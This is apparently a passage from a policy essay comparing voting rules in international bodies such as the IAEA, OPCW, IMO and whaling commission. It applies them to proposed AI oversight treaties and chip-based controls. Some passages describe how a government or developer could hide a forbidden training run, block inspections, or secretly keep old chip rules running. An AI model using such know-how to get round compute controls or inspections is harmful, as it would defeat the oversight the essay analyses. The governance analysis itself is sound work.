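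Finding qualified people may be harder for AI than for trade or climate law. Most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to the UN panel's report as described by Reuters in The Standard (*UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*). Much of that expertise is in the companies an oversight body would investigate. Oweke points out that four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, although governments widely agreed that the panel should be independent of the industry.

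Four industry employees among 40 people writing a general report may do little harm. On a panel of five judging a single company, one employee of that company or a competitor would be a serious problem. A treaty could say:

> A panel of five shall decide whether the company broke the rules. No panellist may be a citizen of any state that is home to the company or its main competitor. No panellist may have worked for either company or owned shares in it during the past three years. If the council has not agreed on the panel within ten days, the director-general shall appoint it.

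In a case about an American developer with a Chinese competitor, this would exclude citizens of the two countries that produce most of the leading models. The panel would lose many of the best-qualified people, but it could still call them as witnesses or hire them as non-voting advisers. The three-year limit on former employees is also a compromise, because a permanent ban would exclude many of the people who have trained a large model, while a short one would admit people who still have friends at the company. The limit does not deal with panellists who hope to work at the company later, so the treaty might also need a waiting period after the case.

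### Whether delegates have to accept the finding

An expert finding has little effect if delegates can block it, as a few governments have done with the Rotterdam Convention experts' advice on chrysotile. WTO panel reports and Kyoto Protocol findings are stronger than the Montreal Protocol committee's recommendations because they take effect unless governments act to stop them.

When a council votes on a breach without an independent panel, "no finding" is the safer default. Once a panel has heard both sides and published its reasons, there is a better case for reversing it:

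> The panel's finding stands unless two-thirds of the council members entitled to vote reject it within 30 days.

The home state would still recuse itself from this vote, and the council would vote separately on any penalty. Delegates could still refuse to impose one, but they could no longer defend the refusal by saying that nobody had established a breach.

How well an expert panel works depends on which questions the treaty gives it. Whether a developer used more computing power than it reported is mostly a question of fact. Whether its model is too dangerous to release also depends on how much risk is acceptable, and technical knowledge gives experts no special authority to decide that for everyone else. If the panel has to decide such questions, governments will have more reason to fight over who sits on it. Drafters can limit this by having the member states set measurable standards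 in advance and asking the panel only whether the company met them.

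## What outvoted members do, and the case for giving some a veto

When an oversight body votes that a company or government broke the rules, the home state has to correct the violation, even if it voted against the finding. Outvoted governments have resisted in several ways. Iran shut inspectors out of its main nuclear sites, and Syria obstructed them for years. The United States and Saudi Arabia lost a vote but then secured a postponement, and Japan left an organisation after being outvoted. Some governments expect such defeats and ask for a veto before they join.

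### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. Its Board of Governors has 35 members and decides nearly everything except the budget by a simple majority of those present and voting. No member has a veto. When the Board finds that a state has broken its inspection agreement, the agency's statute requires it to report the breach to the UN Security Council. In Iran's case, the Board has twice made such a finding and reported it months later.

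| Date | Board decision on Iran | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Finds non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| June 2025 | Finds non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Demands information on uranium and bombed sites | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026 | Repeats the demand | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

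None of these votes was close, but only the 2006 report would have passed under the OPCW Council's rule of two-thirds of all members, which would require 24 votes on the Board.

Iran responded to the 2006 report by ending the wider inspections it had accepted voluntarily and resuming uranium enrichment. The report also moved the case to the Security Council, where five states have a veto. Russia and China did not use theirs. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and, when Iran refused, adopted four rounds of sanctions between December 2006 and June 2010. Iran kept adding centrifuges throughout. The sanctions probably helped bring about the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme, although American and European measures against its oil exports may have done more.

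The negotiators of that deal arranged for a veto to be able to restore sanctions. The Security Council lifted its sanctions, but any party to the deal could report a serious violation. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany started this "snapback" in August 2025. Only four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, when nine were needed, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China could not stop this, but they have refused to accept it. According to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*, they and Iran argue that the procedure was legally invalid and has no consequences. Russia and China had voted for the sanctions in 2006, and sanctions are much weaker when two major economies ignore them.

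The Board made its second finding of non-compliance on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, has since asked whether the agency's resolutions serve as political cover for attacks. The finding is unlikely to have caused Israel's attack, which must have been planned long before the vote. But seeing bombing follow a finding within a day gives a government another reason to keep inspectors out.

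After the strikes, Iran suspended its cooperation. It later let inspectors visit undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not the bombed ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The IAEA has lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* (2026) reports that this would be enough for about ten weapons after further enrichment. Iran's ambassador says safe access to the bombed sites is physically impossible. In late September, Iran's president offered to accept verification, but only as part of a wider agreement.

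The Board's report of 9 September 2026 has gone to the Security Council, which is unlikely to act on it. Russia and China voted against the Board's resolution and can veto new sanctions in the Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the resolution "an exercise in futility" in Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*. That may be too harsh, since the resolution puts the breach on record and governments can cite it to justify their own sanctions. But the Board could make its finding by majority only because it left the penalty to the Security Council, whose members no longer agree on sanctions.

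### Syria and the chemical weapons inspectors

The OPCW's members began voting on Syria to get around Russia's vetoes. A joint OPCW-United Nations team had been naming those responsible for chemical attacks in the Syrian war. In November 2017, after the team blamed Syria's government for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, according to The Trench, a research blog on disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* reports that Russia also vetoed several attempts to restart such investigations.

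Britain then proposed that the OPCW should name the attackers itself. At a special session in June 2018, the members agreed by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. That was 77% of the votes cast, above the two-thirds required. Russia "categorically" objected in *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018), a statement published by its embassy in Nepal. It argued that the convention gave the OPCW no such power and that members could add one only by amending the convention. A single no vote at an amendment conference defeats an amendment, so Russia was in effect claiming a veto. China had a similar aim at the 2023 Rotterdam meeting, when it said that a new annex was really a change to the old one.

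The OPCW set up the team anyway. In its first report, in April 2020, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once in attacks on the town of Latamenah in March 2017. In later reports, it blamed the air force for the 2018 attack on Douma and the Islamic State group for a 2015 attack on Marea. Syria did not cooperate with any of these investigations. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days from July 2020 to declare its remaining weapons and correct its earlier declaration, but Syria let the deadline pass, according to *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights* (2026) by Fadel Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights.

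In April 2021 the OPCW's members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. It was the first time the OPCW had punished a member this way. Syria could no longer vote, stand for the Executive Council or hold office in the organisation, but it could still attend meetings and still had to accept inspections.

The suspension does not seem to have changed what Bashar al-Assad's government did. In OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the Council wrote of "more than 11 years of obstruction", a period that includes nearly four years after the suspension. Losing one vote among 193 matters very little to a government that is fighting for survival and has the support of a permanent member of the Security Council.

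Syria changed course after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government opened sites and archives, and the OPCW announced in May 2026 that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026.

To do so, members had to relax their own condition. The 2021 decision had kept the suspension in place until Syria completed every required step. In OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), members authorised the Council to decide on the basis of progress instead, while insisting that this set no precedent. In late June 2026, 19 of the 26 issues inspectors had raised were still open. A treaty that allows suspensions should probably provide for partial restoration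 from the start. Otherwise a new government may inherit a penalty that it cannot lift for years, however well it behaves.

The 2018 vote was more useful than the 2021 one. It gave investigators a mandate that no single state could cancel, and they named the attackers without Syria's help. An oversight body can make such a decision against a member's wishes because its own staff carry it out.

### How a majority postponed a carbon price on shipping

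In the cases so far, the outvoted state resisted the majority's decision. At the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, the losing side instead won the next vote.

The IMO had negotiated rules that would limit emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded the limits. In April 2025 its environment committee approved a draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions, according to National Law Review's *The US Issues a Detailed Ultimatum Against International "Carbon Tax"* (2025). Saudi Arabia led the opposition, and the American delegation had walked out. Final adoption in October would need a two-thirds majority instead of the simple majority needed for approval, but the supporters seemed safe because they had won 80% of the votes cast in April.

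The US government then tried to change the result. In August three cabinet members warned other governments that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate". Before the October meeting they listed possible penalties for states that voted in favour, including port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions on individual officials.

Nine diplomats anonymously described the pressure to the New York Times. Friedman, Bearak and Smialek report in *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure* that an Asian ambassador was warned that his country's sailors could not go ashore in American ports. Secretary of State Marco Rubio telephoned several governments, and the harshest language went to small or poor states that depend on the United States. European negotiators also reported personal threats, according to E&E News' *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill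 shipping rules*. American officials denied intimidating anyone but said openly that they had derailed the plan, and one acknowledged working with Saudi Arabia to defeat it.

On 17 October 2025 Singapore suggested a delay, and Saudi Arabia called for a vote on it, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO's MEPC Meeting Votes to Delay Adoption of Net-Zero Framework*. The committee voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to postpone the decision for a year. Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* (2025) explains that the motion needed only a simple majority, or 54 of the 106 votes cast. Greece and Cyprus, which both have large shipping industries, broke with most of the European Union and abstained.

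Postponing the rules was therefore much easier than adopting them. A treaty could require the same majority for both, and the Saudi motion would then have failed with 54% of the vote. But this would not have saved the carbon price. If the same 106 states had then voted on adoption, supporters would have needed 71 votes, including at least 22 from the 57 states that had just voted for a delay.

Narrowly winning the vote on the Net-Zero Framework would also have been risky. Under the IMO's anti-pollution treaty, members normally count as having accepted an adopted amendment unless enough of them object. According to IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on Its Eighty-Third Session*, objections from a third of the parties, or from parties whose ships make up half of the world's tonnage, can stop one such amendment. A few countries register a very large share of the world's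 ships, and one of them, Liberia, opposed the framework. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) reports that supporters worried about winning without enough authority. The United States and Saudi Arabia had also proposed requiring explicit acceptance instead, which would have made the rules harder to bring into force.

It is unclear how many votes the threats changed. According to India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO’s Net Zero Framework discussions*, researchers at University College London considered American and Saudi pressure central but thought the change since April probably had several causes. Some governments had real doubts about the cost.

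More than a year later, the carbon price is still on hold. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) reported that observers of the talks in autumn 2026 thought at least two-thirds of states supported a central pricing system. But the talks in early December ended without a deal, and delegates did not hold the session at which they could have adopted the rules. Talks will resume in April 2027, with another important meeting in October. Charges could now start in 2029 at the earliest, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026). WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports that Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, says it may take the matter to the International Court of Justice.

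Even under majority rule, a powerful government can get its way by winning enough votes from states that depend on it. Recusal would not have helped, because nearly every member has ships, fuel or trade at stake. A secret ballot, like those at the Rotterdam meeting of 2023, would make it harder to punish governments for their votes, but it would also stop citizens from learning how their governments voted. A government under pressure could not prove to the United States that it had complied, which may both help and hurt a small state.

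### Opting out of the whaling ban

Some treaties let outvoted members declare that a decision does not bind them. The International Whaling Commission needs three-quarters of the votes cast to change its hunting rules, and a member that objects within 90 days is exempt from the change. In July 1982 the commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to ban commercial whaling. The ban needed 24 votes to pass. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union filed objections.

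All seven countries that voted against the ban on commercial whaling had stopped by the end of the 1980s, at least for a time, even though members could exempt themselves by objecting. The Soviet Union stopped in 1987 despite its objection. Norway, which kept its objection, resumed in 1993. Iceland had not objected in time, so it left the commission in 1992, rejoined ten years later with a reservation and resumed whaling in 2006.

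Japan withdrew its objection in the late 1980s and then hunted under a clause that allows members to kill whales for research. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify. In September 2018 Japan proposed to reopen commercial whaling and to lower the three-quarters threshold for some decisions, and lost 41 to 27. It left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in July 2019. Its limit for 2026 is 412 whales, according to WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026).

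When Japan left the commission, it lost the research exemption, which is open only to members, and its ships no longer hunt in the Antarctic. In this respect, Japan is less free to whale than it was as a member, which is an unusual result of withdrawing.

Japan may also have kept some influence over the commission's votes. In October 2026 a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short of the three-quarters majority it needed. Conservation groups say that several African and Caribbean members now represent Japan's interests, according to dpa's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*. Asked in 2024 about a possible deal with Japan, the commissioner for Antigua and Barbuda pointed to more than $200 million in Japanese support over two decades and replied, "Is that wrong?", according to a press release from the campaign group OceanCare, *NGOs appellieren an Tropenparadies Antigua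 und Barbuda*. Japan has denied buying votes. The absence of two supporters, Finland and Luxembourg, also hurt the sanctuary proposal.

Opt-outs work best when a decision is useful even if some members ignore it. For example, whales benefit from every country that stops hunting them. Opt-outs work badly when a single exempt state can cause most of the harm, such as by continuing to make a chemical weapon that every other state has given up.

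### Why the major powers wanted a veto in 1945

A veto keeps a government from ending up in the position of Iran or Japan. Governments that hold one have usually defended it by pointing to their responsibilities. In June 1945, at the San Francisco conference that drafted the UN Charter, smaller states questioned the Security Council's voting rules, and the four sponsoring powers (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) answered in a joint statement. The Council would be able to order military action, and its permanent members would have to provide most of the forces. The four powers said those members could not be expected to accept a duty to act because of "a decision in which they had not concurred".

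The statement also pointed out that the Charter would reduce the number of states that could block a decision alone, because every member of the League of Nations Council had a veto. It added that five of the Security Council's six elected members could block a resolution together, since a resolution needed seven of the 11 votes.

The sponsors wanted the veto to cover investigations as well as the use of force. They argued that an inquiry could begin a chain of events that ended in military action, and that a permanent member had to be able to stop it at the start. They accepted that no member could veto a discussion, and that a party to a dispute would have to abstain from some votes. Australia proposed removing the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes, but the conference rejected this by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions.

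Many of the abstainers probably disliked the veto but feared having no organisation at all. Tom Connally, a senator on the US delegation, told the other delegates that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but would also have to say that they had torn up the Charter. He then ripped up his copy. The threat was believable because the US Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations.

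The responsibility argument is strongest when a decision commits the objector to do something burdensome, such as enforcing sanctions. Russia and China supported the UN sanctions on Iran of 2006 to 2010 but reject those that returned in 2025. The argument is much weaker for investigations. IAEA and OPCW inspectors have worked for decades without leading to events that obliged a major power to fight.

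A state that is home to a dangerous industry can also argue for a veto on the grounds that the body would be worthless without that state as a member. This gives the state bargaining power, but it doesn't show that a veto would lead to better decisions. The other members have to compare a body that includes the state but cannot act against it with one that could act but has no access to the state's companies. The first can still be worth having if it collects information and binds the other members.

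### The Baruch Plan

A year after San Francisco, the United States, which had defended the veto, proposed giving it up in matters of nuclear weapons. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan for an international authority. The authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, license safer nuclear activities and inspect all countries. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

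Baruch insisted on guaranteed punishment for violations such as building a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. He told the commission that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", though the veto would remain for everything else. He thought a ban without reliable penalties would fail like the peace pacts of the 1920s and 1930s, which had not stopped Germany or Japan.

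The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss control. He rejected any change to the veto.

The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse. In 1946 it could usually rely on only one other vote in the Security Council, Poland's, and blocking a decision took five. Without a veto, the United States and its friends would have decided whether the Soviet Union had broken the agreement and what to do about it. The order of the steps also favoured the Americans. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreign inspectors and stop its own bomb project while the United States kept its weapons for an unspecified time. Even if every state had eventually disarmed, only the United States would have known how to build a bomb.

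Joseph Stalin's government was already developing its own atomic bomb, which it tested in August 1949, and might have refused any plan that would have stopped that work. If so, the veto clause mainly gave it a respectable reason to refuse. The commission approved a report based on the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. When the Security Council voted on the commission's proposals in June 1948, the Soviet Union vetoed them.

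Some Americans thought Baruch should not have made an issue of the veto. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, had overseen the study on which the plan was based, and that study had not mentioned the veto. He thought the promise of swift punishment added nothing to the treaty and made Soviet agreement almost impossible. Punishing a major power for building nuclear weapons would mean war. Whatever the voting rule, other states would decide for themselves whether to fight, so they needed the treaty to give them early warning.

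This criticism seems right for penalties against the strongest states, but it does not apply to inspections, which provide the warning. The United States and the Soviet Union were closer on inspections than their speeches suggest. In December 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that the Security Council veto would have nothing to do with the daily work of international inspectors. They still disagreed about how much power the inspectors would have and who would own the plants.

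### Courses between a veto and a majority

Molotov's distinction suggests one compromise. The most powerful members could have a veto over new duties but none over checks on duties they have already accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention works roughly like this for all of its members, since any of them can stop an amendment but none can stop a challenge inspection alone. A treaty that gave the veto to only a few states might say:

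> A proposal that adds to members' duties fails if any member listed in the annex votes against it. No single member may block an inspection or a finding of breach.

A listed state would know when it joined what others could demand of it, which answers most of the 1945 argument. The weak point is the word "adds", which is open to dispute. Russia described the 2018 decision on naming attackers as a new power, while Britain and its supporters saw it as a way to enforce an old ban. The treaty should therefore list the decisions that the veto covers and treat everything else as enforcement. The list would need frequent updating because the field changes quickly, and each update would be subject to the veto.

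Another possibility is for the treaty to allow opt-outs but set conditions on them. In the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation, a member may object to a decision only on the ground that it is discriminatory or conflicts with the law of the sea. The member must propose another measure with an equivalent effect, and a small panel then reviews the objection. Russia used the procedure in 2013 after receiving no share of the jack mackerel catch. The panel agreed that the decision discriminated against Russia, but found that Russia's replacement was not equivalent and recommended a different one. This seems a clear improvement on the whaling commission's rule, which requires no reasons, because Russia got a fair hearing but could not exempt itself on its own terms.

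Other governments can also penalise an outvoted member that opts out, but this affects its conduct only while they still have something to take away. In the 1980s American law allowed the government to cut the fishing rights in US waters of any country that undermined the whaling ban. Those rights were worth far more to Japan than whaling was, and Japan agreed to withdraw its objection to the ban. But the United States was already reserving its waters for American boats, and by 1988 it had ended most foreign fishing there. Japan had lost the fishing rights that gave it a reason to avoid whaling, and it had already started its research whaling programme.

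Trade measures of this sort do not depend on a vote in the international body. The European Union already charges ships for emissions on voyages to and from its ports and has a separate fuel standard for them. Ship & Bunker expected the IMO's delay to keep these rules in force longer and make them matter more. A company that wants access to a large market has to follow such rules even if its home state voted against an international version.

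Only governments with large markets can use this method, and they choose the rules alone. Shipowners may face several sets of regional rules instead of one global set, and a state that objects may retaliate or complain to the WTO. Governments can also use the same kind of market power to block regulation. In October 2025 the United States threatened port fees, and the threat helped to stop a rule that most members had supported six months earlier.

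## How proposed AI oversight bodies would vote on their own members' developers

No existing international body can order an AI developer to stop work, and the UN's scientific panel on AI cannot even inspect one. Researchers have proposed several new bodies, and three of the proposals describe voting rules in enough detail to apply them to a single case.

Suppose an American developer is secretly training a model that the treaty forbids, in a data centre it has not declared. China has satellite images of the site and a statement from a former employee. The US government calls this evidence weak and opposes any action. Can the body inspect the data centre, order the developer to stop, and penalise the United States if it refuses to enforce the order? (For a Chinese developer with China objecting, the answers would be the same under the first two proposals but not the third.)

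### A council with two members

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In November 2025 its researchers published a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, somewhat less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its leading models. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and smaller ones would not.

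Scher and colleagues propose a treaty governed by an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council would decide by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work, but either Council member could veto its decisions. Other countries could join the treaty, and the Council could invite some of them to its debates, but they would have no vote. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement would work without the two leading powers and that a small council can change the rules quickly.

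Consensus has very different effects depending on what the Council or its inspectors are being asked to approve:

| Decision | What happens if the United States refuses |
|---|---|
| Approving a declared run of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | The run does not start |
| Approving a challenge inspection | The inspection does not take place |
| Pausing a run that shows worrying capabilities | The pause order falls |
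| Keeping an emergency change to the limits | The change lapses after 30 days |
| Finding that a member broke the treaty | There is no finding |

The first row is the only one in which a refusal stops the AI work. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the data centre and approve a declared run in writing before it can start. Either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes, and the draft does not require them to give reasons. An American developer would therefore need written approval from Chinese inspectors to train even a medium-sized model.

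A challenge inspection also needs both countries to agree, but here a refusal may protect a forbidden training run. Under Article X, any member can request an inspection and the treaty's own analysts can prompt one, but the Council must approve it by consensus. The home state then has 24 hours to open the site, and meanwhile officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. The United States could block the inspection by voting no, or delay it, because Article X sets no deadline for the Council's decision.

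Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but leave out its voting rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. This gives developers a perverse incentive to hide runs, because China can veto a declared run, while a developer's own government can veto the inspection of a hidden one.

But hiding would not be easy. The draft requires every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous access to the chips there without a vote. Both governments would also run their own intelligence operations and receive everything the technical body learns. The veto over challenge inspections therefore matters mainly for sites that these measures have missed, or that one side's spies have found but its inspectors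 cannot enter. A government that wanted to help a developer cheat would presumably choose such a site.

The draft does not give the body a reliable way to halt the run either. The technical body can order a pause, but the United States can veto it. A member that discovers a forbidden run must also report and stop it. This duty requires no vote, but the American government can avoid it by continuing to deny that the run exists.

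The director-general can act before the Council agrees only to change the computing limits, the size of cluster that members must declare, or the boundaries of forbidden research, and only if waiting would create a security risk. If a new technique made a run of 5 × 10²³ operations as dangerous as the runs that the treaty already bans, the director-general could lower the limit that day, and a developer halfway through such a run would have to stop. The old limit returns after 30 days unless both Council members approve the new one.

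The draft doesn't make clear whether a Council member could veto the change during those 30 days. The general veto over the technical body has no stated exception, but using it on the first day would defeat the purpose of an emergency power. The draft also doesn't prevent the director-general from issuing the same change again on the thirty-first day. A director-general who did this repeatedly would be unlikely to get a second term, since the appointment needs American and Chinese consent. The power is of little use against the American developer, because its run is already illegal and a lower limit would not get inspectors into the building.

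Penalties also need consensus. If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make a member give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". The United States would block the finding and so avoid these measures.

But Article XII lets China act without a vote. If there is credible evidence of a forbidden project, any member may take "necessary and proportionate" steps against it, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The other members promise not to retaliate. The agreement's own Council reviews the action afterwards, but a finding against it would again need consensus, so China could block any finding against its own action.

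The Baruch Plan would have removed the veto over punishment, whereas MIRI's draft keeps the veto and leaves punishment to individual states. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would use force in this situation whatever a treaty said, and that saying so openly strengthens deterrence. The threat may persuade a government to accept an inspection it could have vetoed. Still, it is strange that a state could bomb a building without a vote when a single vote can keep inspectors out of it. Between two nuclear powers, the threat may not be believable, in which case the veto would block the inspection.

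Recusal would not work in a council of two. If the United States recused itself from votes on its own developers, China would be the only voter, and it could order inspections of its main competitor's data centres and then decide what the inspections had found. If the Council grew to five members, recusal would leave four voters, each with a veto, so the United States would need only one ally to block a decision.

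Changing the default would work better:

> A challenge inspection requested by a member of the Executive Council goes ahead unless every member of the Council votes to stop it.

One member's request would be enough to start an inspection, since that member would vote against stopping it. The draft already guards against the harassment this would normally invite. It limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, requires inspectors to protect secrets, and allows less intrusive monitoring at sensitive sites. The inspected state would still have to approve the team. It should do this in advance, from a standing list, so that it can't reject one inspector after another.

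The Council's only two members are the United States and China. If the developer were British, the British government would have no vote, and the two members could together inspect the developer, order it to halt and penalise it. They could also amend the treaty without Britain's consent. Countries outside the Council would be accepting rules that the two leading AI powers could exempt themselves from.

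### Voting rules built into the chips

Each of the bodies described so far relies on the home state to carry out its decisions. Chips that blocked forbidden computations would make a body much less dependent on that state. Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe such a scheme in *Part III* of a series of reports on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". Each AI chip would have a security processor inside a tamper-resistant casing. The processor could, for example, block the training of a model above a set size unless the model had passed certain safety checks.

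If the American developer used these chips, it couldn't start the forbidden run, so nobody would need to vote to stop it. Governments would vote earlier, when they wrote the rules. A chip would accept new rules only if they carried the required cryptographic signatures, which only the signers can produce, so the hardware would enforce the voting threshold.

In the basic version, a few major states or blocs act as "approvers", and all of them must sign every update. Any approver can therefore block a rule that would hurt its own developers. Aarne and Petrie point out that the system would be only as cautious as its most risk-tolerant approver, and that adding approvers makes this worse. Smaller states could share one signature as a bloc, but they would need their own voting rule to decide when to sign.

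The alternative is to require *k* of *n* votes and give some states more votes than others. Aarne and Petrie say that *n* − *k* votes are enough to block an update, but blocking takes *n* − *k* + 1. If an update needs 67 of 100 votes, a state needs 34 votes, not 33, to veto it alone.

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. No mechanism can ensure that future rules will be neutral, so a majority could slow down a type of chip or model used mainly in one country. It might do this over a political quarrel, or to force a leading country to share its technology. But Aarne and Petrie accept that outvoting one state could be desirable if that state were becoming too powerful. Governments might agree to this if they were unsure enough which of them it would be, though the United States and China can probably guess which state that is.

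Under ordinary consensus rules, a state can keep the old rules in place indefinitely by blocking any change. In the chip scheme, the rules expire after a set period, perhaps three months, and a chip that has not received an update by then locks itself or falls back on more restrictive basic rules. If the United States refused to sign a new limit, American chips would therefore lock or become more restricted along with everyone else's.

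This would put pressure on an objector, but it would also let one state threaten to shut down the industry. A state that had secretly learned to bypass the restrictions could refuse every update and leave only its own chips running. The scheme therefore allows some of the approvers to extend the old rules. With three approvers, the choice looks like this:

| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Who can let them expire | Main danger |
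|---|---|---|
| One | All three acting together | One state secretly keeps the old rules for its own developers |
| Two | Any two | Two states make demands of the third |
| Three | Any one | One state makes demands of the other two |

The danger in the first row is close to the American case. The United States could publicly sign a stricter rule and then secretly sign an extension of the old one for a hidden data centre, where the chips could not detect the newer rule. Aarne and Petrie suggest making chips report which version they are running, but a government could claim that some chips had been lost in transit. They also suggest having each state's signing device number its signatures so that it could not approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

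Being able to switch off particular chips would help deal with missing ones and could also serve as a penalty. Each chip would need an operating licence from a government, renewed regularly. If only the home state issued licences, it could protect its developer by continuing to renew them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so disabling a chip would effectively require consensus among them. An American developer would still be protected, because the United States could keep licensing its chips.

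The number of licences required could be higher. If a chip needs *m* licences from a group of *n* states, *n* − *m* + 1 refusals switch it off. In a group of five, that means five refusals if one licence is needed, three if three are needed, and one if all five are needed, so under the last rule any state can switch off any chip. Scher and colleagues mention something like this last rule as an optional addition to their treaty, in which American and Chinese officials could each permanently shut off the other's chip clusters. Requiring all five licences would give the body real power to halt the American run, but few governments would let a rival switch off their hospitals' and companies' AI services at will. Requiring three of five seems a more plausible compromise, though the United States would care which other four states were in the group.

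None of this works on chips that lack the security processor or that the developer has tampered with. Aarne and Petrie therefore want an international body to oversee chip factories and register data centres, with some inspections to deter tampering, but they do not propose a voting rule for those inspections. If the suspected American data centre contains unregistered chips, China must again ask for permission to inspect it.

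Aarne and Petrie also consider a looser agreement in which chips only prove what they have computed and do not block anything. If one state cheats, the others retaliate, probably by no longer complying themselves. Aarne and Petrie think this may be more stable, because the others can respond as soon as they detect a violation. In their simple model of two rivals, winning the AI race is worth about one and a half times as much as keeping the present balance of power, and the first to cheat has at most a 75% chance of winning. Even a 10% risk of catastrophe could then be enough to keep both sides in the agreement. This gives some support to penalties that need no vote, but the result depends on both governments believing in the risk.

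### Fifty-two per cent of the votes

The third proposal is for a body that would build advanced AI as well as restrict it. The philosopher William MacAskill set out this "Intelsat for AGI" in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would pay for a joint project and promise not to train models outside it using more than 10²⁷ operations without approval. MacAskill describes the proposal as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

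The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Each country's voting power would depend on how many shares it owns. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that do not train forbidden models or attack members. The remaining 23% would be for sale to countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

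Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, which is six of the nine. How much help the United States needs depends on who buys the last 23%, because shares owned by companies drop out of the count. The table assumes that countries in good standing can vote their 10%, which the proposal leaves unclear:

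| Who buys the 23% | US share of the votes | Extra votes the US needs for two-thirds | Share held by all the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all of it | 52.0% | 14.7 of the other 48 | 48.0% |
| Countries and companies buy half each | 58.8% | 7 of the other 36.5 | 41.2% |
| Companies buy all of it | 67.5% | None | 32.5% |

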